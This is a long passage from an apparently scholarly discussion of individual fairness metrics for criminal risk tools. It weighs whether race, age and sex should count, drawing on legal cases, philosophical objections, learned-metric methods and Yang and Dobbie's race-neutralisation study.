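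The principle starts from cases such as parole decisions. Suppose that childhood abuse has left a prisoner prone to violence, and that data show that abuse victims are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps him in prison for this reason may be predicting accurately, but it adds to the harm of a wrong done to him. Hellman sees the same fault in the policy at issue in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), in which the armed forces used sex as a proxy for having a financially dependent spouse. The proxy was accurate, probably because injustice had kept women out of paid work. By contrast, injustice probably does not explain why men can do more chin-ups than women, so the principle does not count against separate fitness standards.

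The link between sex and violence is a harder case. Hellman first considers whether biology could rule out injustice as the cause, but finds the evidence on testosterone conflicting. The way societies raise boys and girls may explain some of the difference in violence, but Hellman is not sure that every difference in upbringing is unjust. So the first question, whether injustice is the cause, has no firm answer.

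Hellman then assumes for the sake of argument that injustice is the cause, and considers how a tool uses sex. If sex is an input, women's scores fall, and Hellman would presume that this is allowed, since most injustice based on sex has harmed women. If the tool instead ranks women only against other women, their scores can rise, which may compound injustice. The parties in *Loomis* disputed whether COMPAS ranked women this way, and Hellman concludes from the vendor's guide that it did.

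A tool that predicts violent rearrest complicates this, because an arrest depends partly on police decisions. Starr cites research suggesting that judges and prosecutors treat women more leniently than men on average. If the police do too, part of the gap in rearrest between men and women comes from how officials treat men, and a man could argue that a higher score penalizes him for that treatment a second time. A regulator would need to know how large this part is before applying Hellman's test confidently.

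Hellman's answer also needs a one-way limit, like the one described for age, because a symmetric metric would let a tool rate women above men as well. With a weight of 0.10 on sex, if p is a woman's chance of the high-risk label and q is the chance of a man with the same age and record, the regulator would need

p ≤ q ≤ p + 0.10.

If the man's chance is 40%, hers must then be between 30% and 40%.

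Hellman's principle also helps separate race from age and sex, which Nguyen and colleagues' argument from disadvantage did not do. For Hellman, it matters whether an injustice caused the correlation. Historical discrimination plausibly explains much of the racial correlation, but it is hard to think of an injustice against the young that would explain why people commit fewer crimes as they age. Applying the principle would therefore mean leaving out race, keeping age, and perhaps allowing sex in one direction, which is quite close to what Nguyen and colleagues want.

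But the principle applies beyond protected attributes. Hellman accepts that it would also make the Constitution more open to claims about neutral rules with unequal effects. Applied consistently, it would count against using an arrest record that unjust policing had inflated.

### Sex and age in European insurance

European Union insurance law has treated sex differently from age. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but Article 5(2) let member states allow proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court whether the exemption was valid.

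Advocate General Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, advised the judges to strike down the EU rule that let insurers set premiums by sex. One reason was that sex, like race, is inseparable from the person, who "has no influence" over it. Kokott thought it would plainly be wrong for a health insurer to link premiums to skin colour because the risk of skin cancer varies with it, and saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination. Kokott also objected that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for things that are harder to measure, such as the work, diet, smoking and social conditions that heavily affect life expectancy.

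The European Court of Justice agreed on the result but gave a narrower reason. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), it held that the directive treats men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's aim. The exemption became invalid on 21 December 2012. In terms of individual fairness, the court held the legislature to its own decision that a man and a woman who differ only in sex are at distance zero.

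Insurers could go on using age because no EU directive on goods and services covered it, not because the court had compared it with sex. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that the EU's directives protect people against age discrimination at work, but for goods and services they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. Insurance Europe (2012), which lobbies for insurers, urged changes to a proposed directive to avoid a similar ruling against using age or disability.

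A metric based on these rules would leave out race and sex but include age, much like one based on the US law on credit. Both sets of rules show that legislators can accept age as a basis for assessing risk without accepting sex, though neither was written for prisons.

### Whether age evens out over a lifetime

Kokott treats age differently because everyone passes through different ages. An insurance product that is expensive for people at one age may be cheap for them at another, so pricing by age need not disadvantage anyone as an individual. Starr grants that youth is not really a group trait, since "everyone has it and then loses it".

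The argument that age-based differences even out over a lifetime works well for insurance. Suppose that, compared with a price that ignores age, a driver pays 300 euros a year too much for ten years and then 100 euros a year too little for thirty years. Both sums come to 3,000 euros, so anyone who drives for all forty years breaks even.

Suppose that a court's use of a risk tool adds six months to a prison sentence at age 20 and takes six months off one at 45, compared with a tool that ignores age. A man sentenced only at 20 serves six extra months, and a man sentenced only at 45 serves six fewer. The two changes cancel out only for someone sentenced at both ages. A man who served extra time at 20 is therefore compensated only if he returns to crime, which is close to the reverse of what a justice system should do.

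Even a man whose longer and shorter sentences balance out may be worse off, because a longer sentence at 20 can keep him from training or a first job, and six months less at 45 will not restore them. The rules may also have changed by the time he is 45. The argument is stronger within a single long sentence, where the prison reassesses the same person as he ages. The prisoner in the earlier PATTERN example could not qualify for the extra release credits at 25 but could at 45, if he was still in prison.

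A weaker version of the argument survives. A rule based on age treats everyone the same way at the same age, so it doesn't divide people into permanent classes, one of which is always treated worse. This doesn't compensate the man sentenced at 20, but it means the rule doesn't mark him as a lesser kind of person. The same can't be said of a rule based on race, or of one based on sex, since very few people live part of their lives as each sex.

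### Whether sex belongs with age

The main objection to leaving out sex is that doing so overstates women's risk. Suppose that 30% of men and 20% of women with a certain record are rearrested, and that 80% of the people with this record are men. A tool that ignores sex will give everyone with this record the average risk, 28%. That is 2 points too low for the men and 8 points too high for the women. The error is larger for women because there are fewer of them, so the average is closer to the men's rate. Hellman cites a study that found this kind of overestimate in a real tool.

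This reply is serious, but it applies to age and race as well as sex. Ignoring age overstates the risk of older defendants in the same way, and ignoring race would overstate the risk of any racial group whose rearrest rate was lower than its members' records suggested. Anyone who rejects accuracy as a sufficient reason to include race can't treat it as sufficient for sex. They need a further reason, and the best one seems to be Hellman's, that the error harms the sex that has suffered more injustice. That reason supports lowering women's scores but never raising them.

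Kokott's objection to substitutes suggests a partial remedy. If women's lower rate partly reflects things a court can record, such as less violence in their past, a tool can use those facts for both sexes. A metric that ignores sex will allow this as long as it takes those facts into account. The tool will probably still overestimate the risk somewhat for women whose records are the same as men's.

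Age and sex should therefore be considered separately. The case for including age is stronger because its use is easier to defend legally, its correlation with crime has no obvious injustice behind it, and everyone grows older. The only argument for including sex is accuracy, with a reason to apply it in only one direction. A regulator could reasonably include age, with a low weight at sentencing because youth also reduces blame, and leave sex out unless evidence showed that a particular tool overstated women's risk. The tool could then correct for this, but the one-way limit would stop it from rating any woman as higher risk than a man of the same age with the same record.

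## The objection that similarity cannot settle what is fair

Every argument so far about which attributes to leave out has relied on constitutional law, the causes of crime, or what people can control, not on the Lipschitz condition. Mathematically, a metric that leaves out age and counts race is just as valid as one that leaves out race and counts age. If the metric counts race, a tool that scores Black defendants higher than white defendants with the same record can satisfy the condition. Several critics conclude that the condition adds nothing to the moral judgments made in choosing the attributes.

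### "Treat like cases alike"

The objection is older than individual fairness. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), Westen argued that the principle of treating likes alike has no content of its own. Burton sets out the argument in a reply from the same year, *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*. "Alike" must mean alike in the respects that matter morally, because no two people are alike in every respect, so the principle would apply to nobody if it required that, and any two people are alike in some respect, so everyone would have to get the same treatment if that were enough. We therefore need a separate standard to identify the respects that matter, and once we have it we can apply it directly, so the principle of equality adds nothing.

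Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, connects this argument with constitutional law by arguing that a court cannot tell from the idea of equality whether two people are "similarly situated". The justices' disagreement in the 1920 fertilizer tax case is an example.

Burton replies that the same reasoning would make rules empty too. The Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but a court deciding whether this covers hanging the governor in effigy must ask whether the act is more like criticising the governor in a speech or more like hanging a person. Similarly, anyone applying a rule to count convictions has to decide whether a juvenile court's finding is enough like an adult conviction. Burton concludes that we should reject an argument that would abolish rules along with equality.

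Westen argues that the principle is both empty and superfluous, but only the first charge applies to the Lipschitz condition. Westen considers the principle superfluous because the standard already prescribes how to treat each person, so equal treatment follows automatically. A similarity metric doesn't prescribe anyone's score. Counting a year of age as 0.01 doesn't restrict scores without the further rule that they may differ by no more than the distance. The condition also has consequences that a regulator may not foresee. For example, a metric that leaves out race still allows a racial gap in scores if the racial groups differ in age.

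### Judging fairness before measuring similarity

Fleisher applies the charge of emptiness to individual fairness. A metric already contains judgments about which differences it is fair to consider, so individual fairness can't define fairness without going in a circle. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues fits this argument because it starts with participants' judgments of fairness and uses them to evaluate the metric. Participants see two defendants whom a similarity function rates as highly similar but an AI model puts in different risk classes. Each time a participant calls the different classes fair, the function's "badness" score goes up by one.

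One defence is that a metric combines many separate judgments, so applying the condition can reveal violations nobody had noticed. Fleisher finds this promising, though it gives up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. That matters little for an audit, because a regulator who has already decided that race shouldn't count needs a way to find the defendants whom a tool treats differently, not an explanation of why race shouldn't count. But someone still has to supply the judgments. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) calls translating similarity into a metric an ill-posed mathematical question "without further context", and attributes the limited use of individual fairness to this difficulty.

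In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) links the choice of metric to beliefs about why groups differ. Someone who thinks the differences come from personal choices can use a "raw" metric, which compares people on their recorded features without adjustment. Someone who blames unjust structures can adjust the features. For example, a student who took an exam in a second language may be better qualified than a native speaker with the same mark. Binns argues that each view also has a matching group measure. The raw metric goes with equal calibration, under which people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome in every group, and the adjusted metric goes with statistical parity. The real conflict is therefore between views about the causes of inequality, and someone with either view can choose an individual or a group measure.

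A metric that leaves out race and counts arrests is a raw metric, because it treats ten arrests as ten whoever the defendant is. It assumes that policing doesn't distort the record, even though it may look neutral. Luck egalitarianism, which Binns discusses, holds that people should be worse off only through their own choices and not through their circumstances, so it would exclude age and sex along with race. Neither approach by itself explains why a metric should leave out race but keep age and sex, so that combination depends on the separate arguments about law, injustice and accuracy.

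The same choice arises when a court or researcher tests for discrimination by comparing a complainant with someone similar. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) imagine Clara, a mother whose university refused her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. Mike also published 12 papers and was refused, so a comparison with all else equal defeats her claim. But if Clara published several fewer papers because of motherhood, the right comparison may be with Vincent, who published 18 and got tenure. Álvarez and Ruggieri don't claim that either comparison is better, but they insist that choosing between them is a normative decision. A metric that ignores race matches a Black defendant with ten arrests to the white defendant with ten arrests, not the one with five.

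### Raising scores without violating the condition

Fleisher also argues that a tool can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. Suppose a risk tool satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and its creators then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. If a 20-year-old scored 0.35 and a 45-year-old with the same record scored 0.10, adding 0.30 gives them 0.65 and 0.40. Both now reach a high-risk cutoff of 0.40, but their scores are still 0.25 apart, so the tool still satisfies the condition under the same metric. No choice about whether the metric includes race, age or sex can prevent this, because the condition limits only the differences between people's scores.

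A defender could call the increase unjust without calling it unfair. Fleisher replies that fairness usually requires treatment that people could not reasonably reject, and that a notion of fairness that permits this increase would do little to make machine learning more ethical. A better defence is that the condition is only one requirement among several. An auditor who compared the average score with the actual rearrest rate would notice the increase immediately.

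Räz points out that a uniform increase in scores need not discriminate, since it doesn't single anyone out. But it can hurt one group much more than another if their scores are distributed differently and the cutoff stays the same. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, and 20 in each group score 0.60. In group A, another 50 score 0.36 and 30 score 0.20. In group B, 10 score 0.36 and 70 score 0.20. At a cutoff of 0.40, the tool labels 20% of each group high risk. If its creators add 0.05 to every score, it labels 70% of group A and 30% of group B high risk.

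Räz also constructs more selective changes. A local contraction moves all scores within an interval to a single point and shifts scores on either side so that no difference grows. A folding map reverses the order of scores within the interval. Räz's examples concern job applicants, for whom a low score is harmful, so the versions here raise scores instead. The contraction moves every score between 0.30 and 0.40 up to 0.40 and raises lower scores by 0.10. The folding map turns 0.38 into 0.42 but 0.32 into 0.48, and raises scores below 0.30 by 0.20. Neither changes scores above 0.40.

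| Original score | Members of A | Members of B | After contraction | After folding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 50 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Both groups start with an average score of 0.325. The contraction raises the averages to 0.395 for A and 0.375 for B, and folding raises them to 0.465 and 0.425. No two people's scores are further apart than before, so a tool that satisfied the condition still does. Räz proves more generally that if the two groups have equal shares on the side of the interval where scores shift, the group with more members throughout the interval is affected at least as much as the other, and folding doubles the gap.

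Leaving race out of the metric doesn't prevent these changes, because they depend only on the original score. Two defendants who differ only in race still get identical scores afterwards. Leaving race out does limit the harm, because the gap in average scores still can't exceed the Earthmover distance between the groups. But that limit doesn't apply to labels assigned by a fixed cutoff, so the uniform increase in the example could produce a gap of 40 percentage points.

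These changes to scores can happen unintentionally. Räz notes that contractions may arise when someone normalises scores or sorts them into risk bands of equal size. An auditor can detect a reversal by checking the order of the scores, but this would not reveal a contraction that preserves the order. Räz therefore recommends combining individual fairness with group measures and, in some contexts, with a requirement to preserve order.

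### Features that identify everyone

Under the discrete metric, where any difference in features counts as the maximum distance of 1, leaving out race can fail to prevent racial discrimination. Suppose a Black defendant was born on 3 March and a white defendant on 4 March of the same year, and they have the same sex and record. If the metric includes exact date of birth, they are at distance 1, and a tool is allowed to label one high risk and the other low risk because of their race. At the other extreme, a metric that puts everyone at distance zero requires the tool to treat them all the same.

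Räz defines "absolute individual fairness" as giving the same prediction to any two people with exactly the same true chance of the outcome. The definition doesn't limit how differently a tool can treat people whose chances differ. Under it, nobody has to decide whether age, sex or race is relevant. But race still affects who counts as similar if Black and white defendants with the same file have different chances of rearrest. And if the files are detailed, hardly any two people have exactly the same chance. Defendants with chances of 0.300 and 0.301 count as different, so almost every tool satisfies the definition.

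Räz and Binns disagree about what such detail implies. Binns argues that individual fairness is a fine-grained form of group generalisation. A model scores a defendant based on what happened to earlier people with the same features, whereas the legal ideal of individual justice requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own, including facts that nobody thought to record. Räz objects that if the features distinguish everyone, the condition permits a different decision for each person, which makes it a kind of individualised justice.

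Räz is right that the condition doesn't force a decision-maker to group people. But in this case it also permits drawing lots, so meeting it doesn't show that anyone considered the individual. Binns is right about risk tools, which have to learn from other people's cases however detailed a person's file is. A metric that counts age and sex even lets the tool score a 20-year-old man higher because of what other young men did.

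### Values with no exchange rate

A metric that adds age and sex together has to set how many years of age count as much as a difference in sex. The earlier example metric set this at ten. Fleisher argues that some moral values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be traded off against each other in this way. For example, an admissions committee might be unable to decide between two applicants with the same grades and test scores, one of whom has done charity work while the other has won science competitions. If the science student retakes the test and gains 20 points, the committee might still be unable to decide. But if the two applicants had been exactly equal before, the 20 points would have broken the tie.

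The same thing can happen with a risk tool if the regulator wants the metric to reflect both danger and blame. Let r be a 45-year-old with no convictions, x a 20-year-old with no convictions, and y a 45-year-old with one conviction. Youth makes x more dangerous than r but less to blame for the same act, so the regulator can't say whether x or y is closer to r. Adding an arrest to y's record gives y⁺, who is clearly further from r than y is, but the regulator still can't say whether x or y⁺ is closer. If being unable to say means that the distances are equal, then

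d(r, x) = d(r, y),
d(r, x) = d(r, y⁺),
d(r, y) < d(r, y⁺),

and no numbers satisfy all three.

The weak step in the argument is treating indecision as equality. The regulator could accept any distance between r and x from 0.15 to 0.30 and then pick one, as legislators do when they set a maximum sentence. This would produce a metric, but a partly arbitrary one, so two regulators with the same values could certify different tools. Fleisher also considers replacing the numbers with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom, which would restrict tools much less.

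This difficulty affects the weights on age and sex but not the decision to leave out race, because a weight of zero requires no exchange rate between race and other attributes. The rule that two defendants who differ only in race must get the same score doesn't even need a metric, so the objection doesn't apply to it at all.

### Eva's dilemma and base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, poses a dilemma about protected attributes. A metric that counts race can allow different predictions for two people who are alike in everything else, which the Lipschitz condition seemed designed to prevent. If the designer leaves race out, they still have to decide what to do about permitted features that are correlated with it, and how much correlation is too much. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), a framework for systems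 that make a series of decisions, leaves sensitive features out of its distance so that they can't justify unequal treatment. This avoids the problem with counting race but leaves open how to treat correlated features.

A metric that leaves out race but includes age and sex has two problems: it allows different predictions for a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, and it counts features correlated with race. Age is one of these features wherever one racial group is younger than another, as in the Broward County data. A designer who removed everything correlated with race would have to remove age and probably arrests. To justify keeping age, the designer must argue that its relevance outweighs its correlation with race, which can't be shown by a correlation coefficient.

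Dwork and colleagues suggest using machine learning to build the metric. Eva objects that this relies on a second algorithm, which picks the features that best predict the outcome, and that someone has to check whether that algorithm is fair. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition requires another metric, and so another algorithm, without end. Checking it by some other criterion leaves unexplained why the Lipschitz condition doesn't apply to it too, and not checking it means trusting it blindly. If the outcome is rearrest, the second algorithm would probably pick age and sex. It would also pick race if race improved its predictions, unless a person excluded it, and excluding it would be the moral judgment that the algorithm was supposed to replace.

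Even without this problem, several equally accurate models may use different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. One model might use a defendant's current age and another the age at first arrest. Two 45-year-old men, one first arrested at 18 and the other at 40, have the same value in the first model but differ by 22 years in the second. Eva doubts that human judges could choose between such metrics reliably, and notes that they may bring in their own biases. Asking the people affected doesn't settle the choice either, because they would disagree. A 20-year-old would want a metric that ignores age, so that the tool had to treat him like a 45-year-old, while the 45-year-old would prefer one that counts it.

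Eva therefore proposes to compare groups instead. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. This sets a maximum difference, like the Lipschitz condition, but also a minimum. If police rearrest 30% of men and 20% of women, the average scores must differ by 0.10. A tool that gave both sexes the same average would fail, and Eva considers it manifestly unfair to give women similar predictions to men when women's base rate is much lower.

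The version of this minimum for individuals is the inverse Lipschitz condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≥ d(x, y).

A converse condition, requiring the difference in treatment to be at least as large as the distance between two people, would give a 60-year-old grounds for complaint if he got the same score as a 20-year-old. Ordinary individual fairness gives him none. Eva thinks the converse is at least as well motivated as the original. Together, the two conditions require the difference in treatment to equal the distance exactly, which is impossible under the example metric. Suppose a man and a woman aged 20 and a man and a woman aged 30 all have the same record. The younger man and the older woman are 0.20 apart, as are the older man and the younger woman. Every other pair is 0.10 apart. The scores of the older man and the younger woman must then both lie exactly halfway between those of the younger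 man and the older woman. That would make the two scores equal, though they must be 0.20 apart.

Groups avoid this problem because each has a single base rate. But base rate tracking can leave out race while keeping age and sex only by not comparing racial groups at all. If the rearrest rates of two racial groups differ by 0.10, their average scores must also differ by 0.10. In the earlier example of two groups with different ages, a metric that ignored race allowed a gap of at most 0.06, so no tool could satisfy both requirements. The rearrest rate may also partly reflect discriminatory policing. Eva notes that one could accept the higher scores as fair predictions and then favour the disadvantaged group when making decisions. That would move the choice about race from the metric to the decision, where US courts would apply strict scrutiny.

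Base rate tracking also does little to constrain individual scores. If a tool swaps the scores of a low-risk and a high-risk member of the same group, the group's average stays the same. Eva replies that other group measures, such as equal error rates, would detect many such swaps. But a single swap would barely change those measures. The Lipschitz condition can detect even a single swap, provided the metric places one of the two people close to someone who got an ordinary score.

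### Making the choice public

Dwork and colleagues call their method agnostic about whether the metric is correct. They point out that colleges, advertisers and lenders already use metrics, such as credit scores, and they want these metrics made public. On this view, the need for someone to make a moral choice is no objection to the framework, which is meant to make that choice public.

A regulator who publishes weights of 0 for race, 0.10 for sex and 0.01 for each year of age gives defendants and courts something definite to dispute, which COMPAS does not. This is a good answer to the charge that individual fairness is useless. Räz accepts that making the choice explicit has value, but asks why it should be stated as a metric when other requirements would make it explicit too. For age, another requirement may well be clearer. One example is the rule that an older defendant may never score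 higher than a younger one with the same sex and record, which no symmetric distance can express.

The answer also depends on publishing the full choice of metric, but "include age and sex but ignore race" doesn't specify the weights, how to combine the factors or whether to adjust arrests. Publishing an unfair metric also doesn't make it fair. Westen wanted lawyers to stop talking about equality because the word caused confusion, and "individually fair" could similarly mislead people if an agency used it to advertise a risk tool. A regulator could reduce the confusion by certifying only that a tool passed under a named metric, and by reporting separately whether its scores match actual rearrest rates.

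## Removing race from a learned metric while keeping age and sex

A regulator can estimate figures such as 0.01 per year of age instead of inventing them, because researchers have developed ways to learn a metric from data or from people's judgments about who is similar. But other features correlate with race, so a learned metric can reintroduce race after the designer has removed it. Age is one of these features, so removing race thoroughly may also remove some information about age.

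### Deleting the race column

Most of this research uses the same form of distance:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)).

Here x and y list two people's features as numbers, and K is a square table of weights. Its diagonal entries weight single features, and the other entries let differences in two features reinforce or offset each other. Statisticians call the resulting distance a Mahalanobis distance. K has to be positive semidefinite, which means the squared distance is never negative.

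Deleting race means setting its row and column of K to zero. Requiring race's diagonal entry to be zero is enough, because in a positive semidefinite matrix this forces the rest of that row and column to be zero. Two people who differ only in race are then at distance zero.

Removing race from a metric leaves its other features unchanged. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie studied men awaiting trial in New York City, using eleven inputs similar to those of the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial tool. All eleven were correlated with race, so a designer who deleted every correlated input would have none left. Black defendants were 31.1 years old on average, compared with 34.0 for white defendants, and had about twice as many prior misdemeanor convictions.

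### Removing the directions that carry race

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, remove combinations of features instead of single columns. Their first method, FACE, starts with groups whose members ought to count as the same for the task, for example copies of one résumé under different names. It subtracts each group's average from its members and then uses factor analysis to find the directions in which the members still vary most. Since the members are supposed to be equivalent, variation in these directions should not count. If P is the matrix that picks out the part of a difference lying in these directions, the metric uses

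K = I − P,

where I is the identity matrix, which counts every direction equally. A difference that lies wholly in a removed direction then adds no distance.

The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labeled as comparable or not comparable. It looks for the K that makes these labels most likely, on the assumption that

Pr(comparable) = 2 / (1 + exp(d²(x, y))).

The probability is 1 at distance zero and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

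FACE gives biased results if its groups mix people who differ in relevant ways. To keep age and sex in the metric, the designer must therefore group together only people of the same age and sex. A group with both a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old would lead FACE to remove age as well as race. The designer thus makes much of the choice of metric when forming the groups.

A designer with racial data can do without such groups by fitting a linear model that predicts race from the other features and removing the direction its coefficients give. There is little published evidence on how well any of this works for race and risk tools. Mukherjee and colleagues removed a gender direction on Adult, a census dataset that fairness researchers often use. They addressed race only through names, in tests on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words.

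### When age and race point the same way

Suppose a file contains only age and arrests, and that in some county Black defendants are on average three years younger than white defendants and have two more arrests. Let a difference of ten years in age or five arrests count as one unit, equal to a distance of 0.10. Suppose also that within each racial group age and arrests are unrelated and have the same spread when measured in these units.

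In units, the difference between the two groups' averages is (−0.3, 0.4). Scaled to length one, this gives the race direction w = (−0.6, 0.8). Once K = I − wwᵀ removes it, only the direction at right angles to it is left, which is (0.8, 0.6). The distance becomes

d(x, y) = 0.10 × |0.8 × (difference in age)/10 + 0.6 × (difference in arrests)/5|,

with both differences taken as x minus y.

| How x differs from y | Distance before | Distance after |
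| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years older | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 more arrests | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 8 years older, 3 more arrests | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 years younger, 4 more arrests | 0.10 | 0 |

Age loses a fifth of its weight, which may be acceptable. The last row shows a worse problem. Being younger and having more arrests both predict rearrest, so these are the two people that users of a risk tool would most want it to separate, and the new metric prevents this. It also puts a 20-year-old with eight arrests at distance zero from a 32-year-old with none, even if both are white.

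In return, the racial gap disappears. If the two groups differ only in their averages, they have identical distributions along the remaining direction, so the Earthmover distance between them is zero. Any tool that satisfies the Lipschitz condition must then give both groups the same average score. The designer has therefore imposed statistical parity while trying to remove race from an individual measure.

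The designer has to decide whether the part of age that correlates with race counts as age or as race. If it counts as race, the table above is the result. If it counts as age, the designer should leave age alone and remove race only from the other features. Here the only other feature is arrests, so removing its racial component by this method deletes it, and the metric still carries race through age. With more features, the designer could look for race directions among the features other than age and lose less. The designer can't settle this choice from the data, because the correlation is the same either way. The reasons for including age, such as its weak legal protection and the lack of an obvious injustice behind its link with crime, favour counting the shared part as age.

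Sex is usually easier to keep. If both racial groups contain the same share of men, the difference between their averages has no sex component, and removing that difference from the metric leaves the weight on sex unchanged.

### Training a tool to follow the metric

Once there is a metric, someone still has to build a tool that satisfies it. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, trained models to keep their errors small even after an adversary had moved people along the sensitive directions. Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *SENSEI*, limit changes in the output itself, which is closer to the Lipschitz condition. Their method minimises

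average prediction error + ρ × R,

where R is the largest average change in output that anyone could cause by replacing each person with another, if the replacements are on average no more than ε away under the metric. The constant ρ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. In each round of training, the algorithm takes a small sample of people, searches for the replacement that changes each person's output most for its distance, and adjusts the model to reduce both the errors and these changes.

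Yurochkin and Sun compare this to a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The algorithm searches for the worst replacement instead of testing one kind, as the study did.

The guarantee covers people on average, while the original condition protects every pair. If R is at most 0.01, a replacement within ε can change the output by 0.10 or more for at most 10% of people.

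Yurochkin and Sun tested the method on predicting incomes, classifying occupations and detecting toxic comments. In the toxic-comment test, an ordinary classifier's output often changed when one identity word, such as "gay" or "muslim", replaced another. With the new method, the share of comments whose classification stayed the same rose from 62% to 77%, while balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.1%. The gain is useful and the loss is small, but the method enforces whatever metric the designer supplies. With the metric in the two-feature example, it would push a tool to give the same score to the 20-year-old with eight arrests and the 32-year-old with none.

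### Counterfactual twins

A causal model offers a different way to separate age from race, by asking what race affects instead of what it is correlated with. Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction Ŷ fair if, for a person with features x and protected attribute a, it would have had the same distribution had the attribute been a′:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

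U stands for background factors that the protected attribute does not affect. To apply the test, an analyst infers these factors from the person's file, changes the person's race in the model, and recalculates every feature that race affects. This produces a counterfactual twin, and the analyst compares the prediction for the twin with the prediction for the person.

Kusner and colleagues say individual fairness leaves open how to define similarity, which they consider both a strength and a weakness. Later work uses their idea to define it. *Causal Fair Metric* (2023) requires the distance between a person and their twin to be zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) makes the same requirement and shows that an ordinary distance can also overstate a change. In its example, one feature affects another, so a change of 0.05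 in the first causes a change of 0.10 in the second. An ordinary distance adds these to get 0.15, although only one thing about the person has changed.

This approach works well for age and sex. Race does not cause a person's date of birth or sex, so the twin has the same age and sex, and both features can keep their full weight despite the correlation between race and age.

The result is less expected for the criminal record. If police arrest Black people twice as often as white people for the same conduct, a Black defendant with ten arrests has a white twin with five, and the distance between them is zero. At 0.02 per arrest, the distances are the same as under the earlier race-aware metric that halves Black defendants' arrests.

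| Metric | Black and white, same file | Black with 10 arrests, white with 5 | Ages 20 and 45, otherwise alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race column deleted | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Race direction removed | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Counterfactual twins | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |

A metric built on counterfactual twins is race-aware whenever race affects the record. A regulator who adopted it to "leave out race" would therefore face the legal objections to classifying people by race.

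The result also depends on a model that nobody can fully check. If the difference in arrests comes from something correlated with race but not caused by it, the white twin has ten arrests, not five. Arrest records alone can't show which model is right. The test also treats all effects of race alike. If discrimination in housing and schools had led some Black defendants to offend more, their white twins would have shorter records, just as they would if biased policing were the only cause. A model of defendants can also miss effects of race on who becomes a defendant. If police arrest Black teenagers for things they ignore in white teenagers, race helps explain why Black defendants are younger, even though it affects nobody's age.

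### Estimating with race and then neutralising it

Yang and Dobbie propose a method that needs race data to build the tool but not to score a defendant. It starts from the reason why deleting race from a regression doesn't work. Suppose that the chance of missing a court date is

Y = b₀ + b₁C + b₂B + error,

where C is 1 for someone with a criminal record and B is 1 for someone Black. If the analyst leaves out B, the estimated weight on C is no longer b₁ but

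b₁ + b₂a,

where a measures how strongly being Black goes with having a record. The extra term b₂a is the part of the record's weight that stands in for race.

In an invented example with 50 Black and 50 white defendants, 40 of the Black defendants and 15 of the white defendants have a record. A record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted chance of missing court when the regression includes race and 70.7 points when it leaves race out, so the proxy effect is 16.6 points.

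Yang and Dobbie therefore estimate the weights with race included, and then give everyone the same value for race, the population average B̄, when making predictions:

Ŷ = b₀ + b₁C + b₂B̄.

Two people who differ only in race now get the same prediction, and a record counts for 54.1 points. In the example, the average prediction is 0.64 for Black defendants and 0.37 for white defendants, compared with 0.67 and 0.32 if the analyst had just deleted race. A gap remains because a larger share of the Black defendants have a record.

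This method builds a tool, but a designer could also use the same regression to set the weights of a metric. To find the distance between two people, the designer would multiply their difference in each feature except race by the size of that feature's weight, then add the results. The metric would still include age and sex, but their weights would exclude the part that stands in for race.

The New York data cover 264,379 cases from 2008 to 2013, all of them Black or white men whom judges had released before trial. Yang and Dobbie simulated what would happen if the city released the 50% of these defendants with the lowest predicted chance of missing court:

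| How the model treats race | Black share of those released | Released defendants who miss court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses it | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Leaves it out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Estimates with it, then neutralises it | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Takes all weights from white defendants | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Black men made up 76% of the sample. Leaving race out raises their share of releases by about six points, and neutralising it adds almost one more. Yang and Dobbie estimate that neutralising race would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over the period, with 76 more missed appearances. The benefit shrinks when judges release more people, and at a release rate of 90% it is only 0.05 points.

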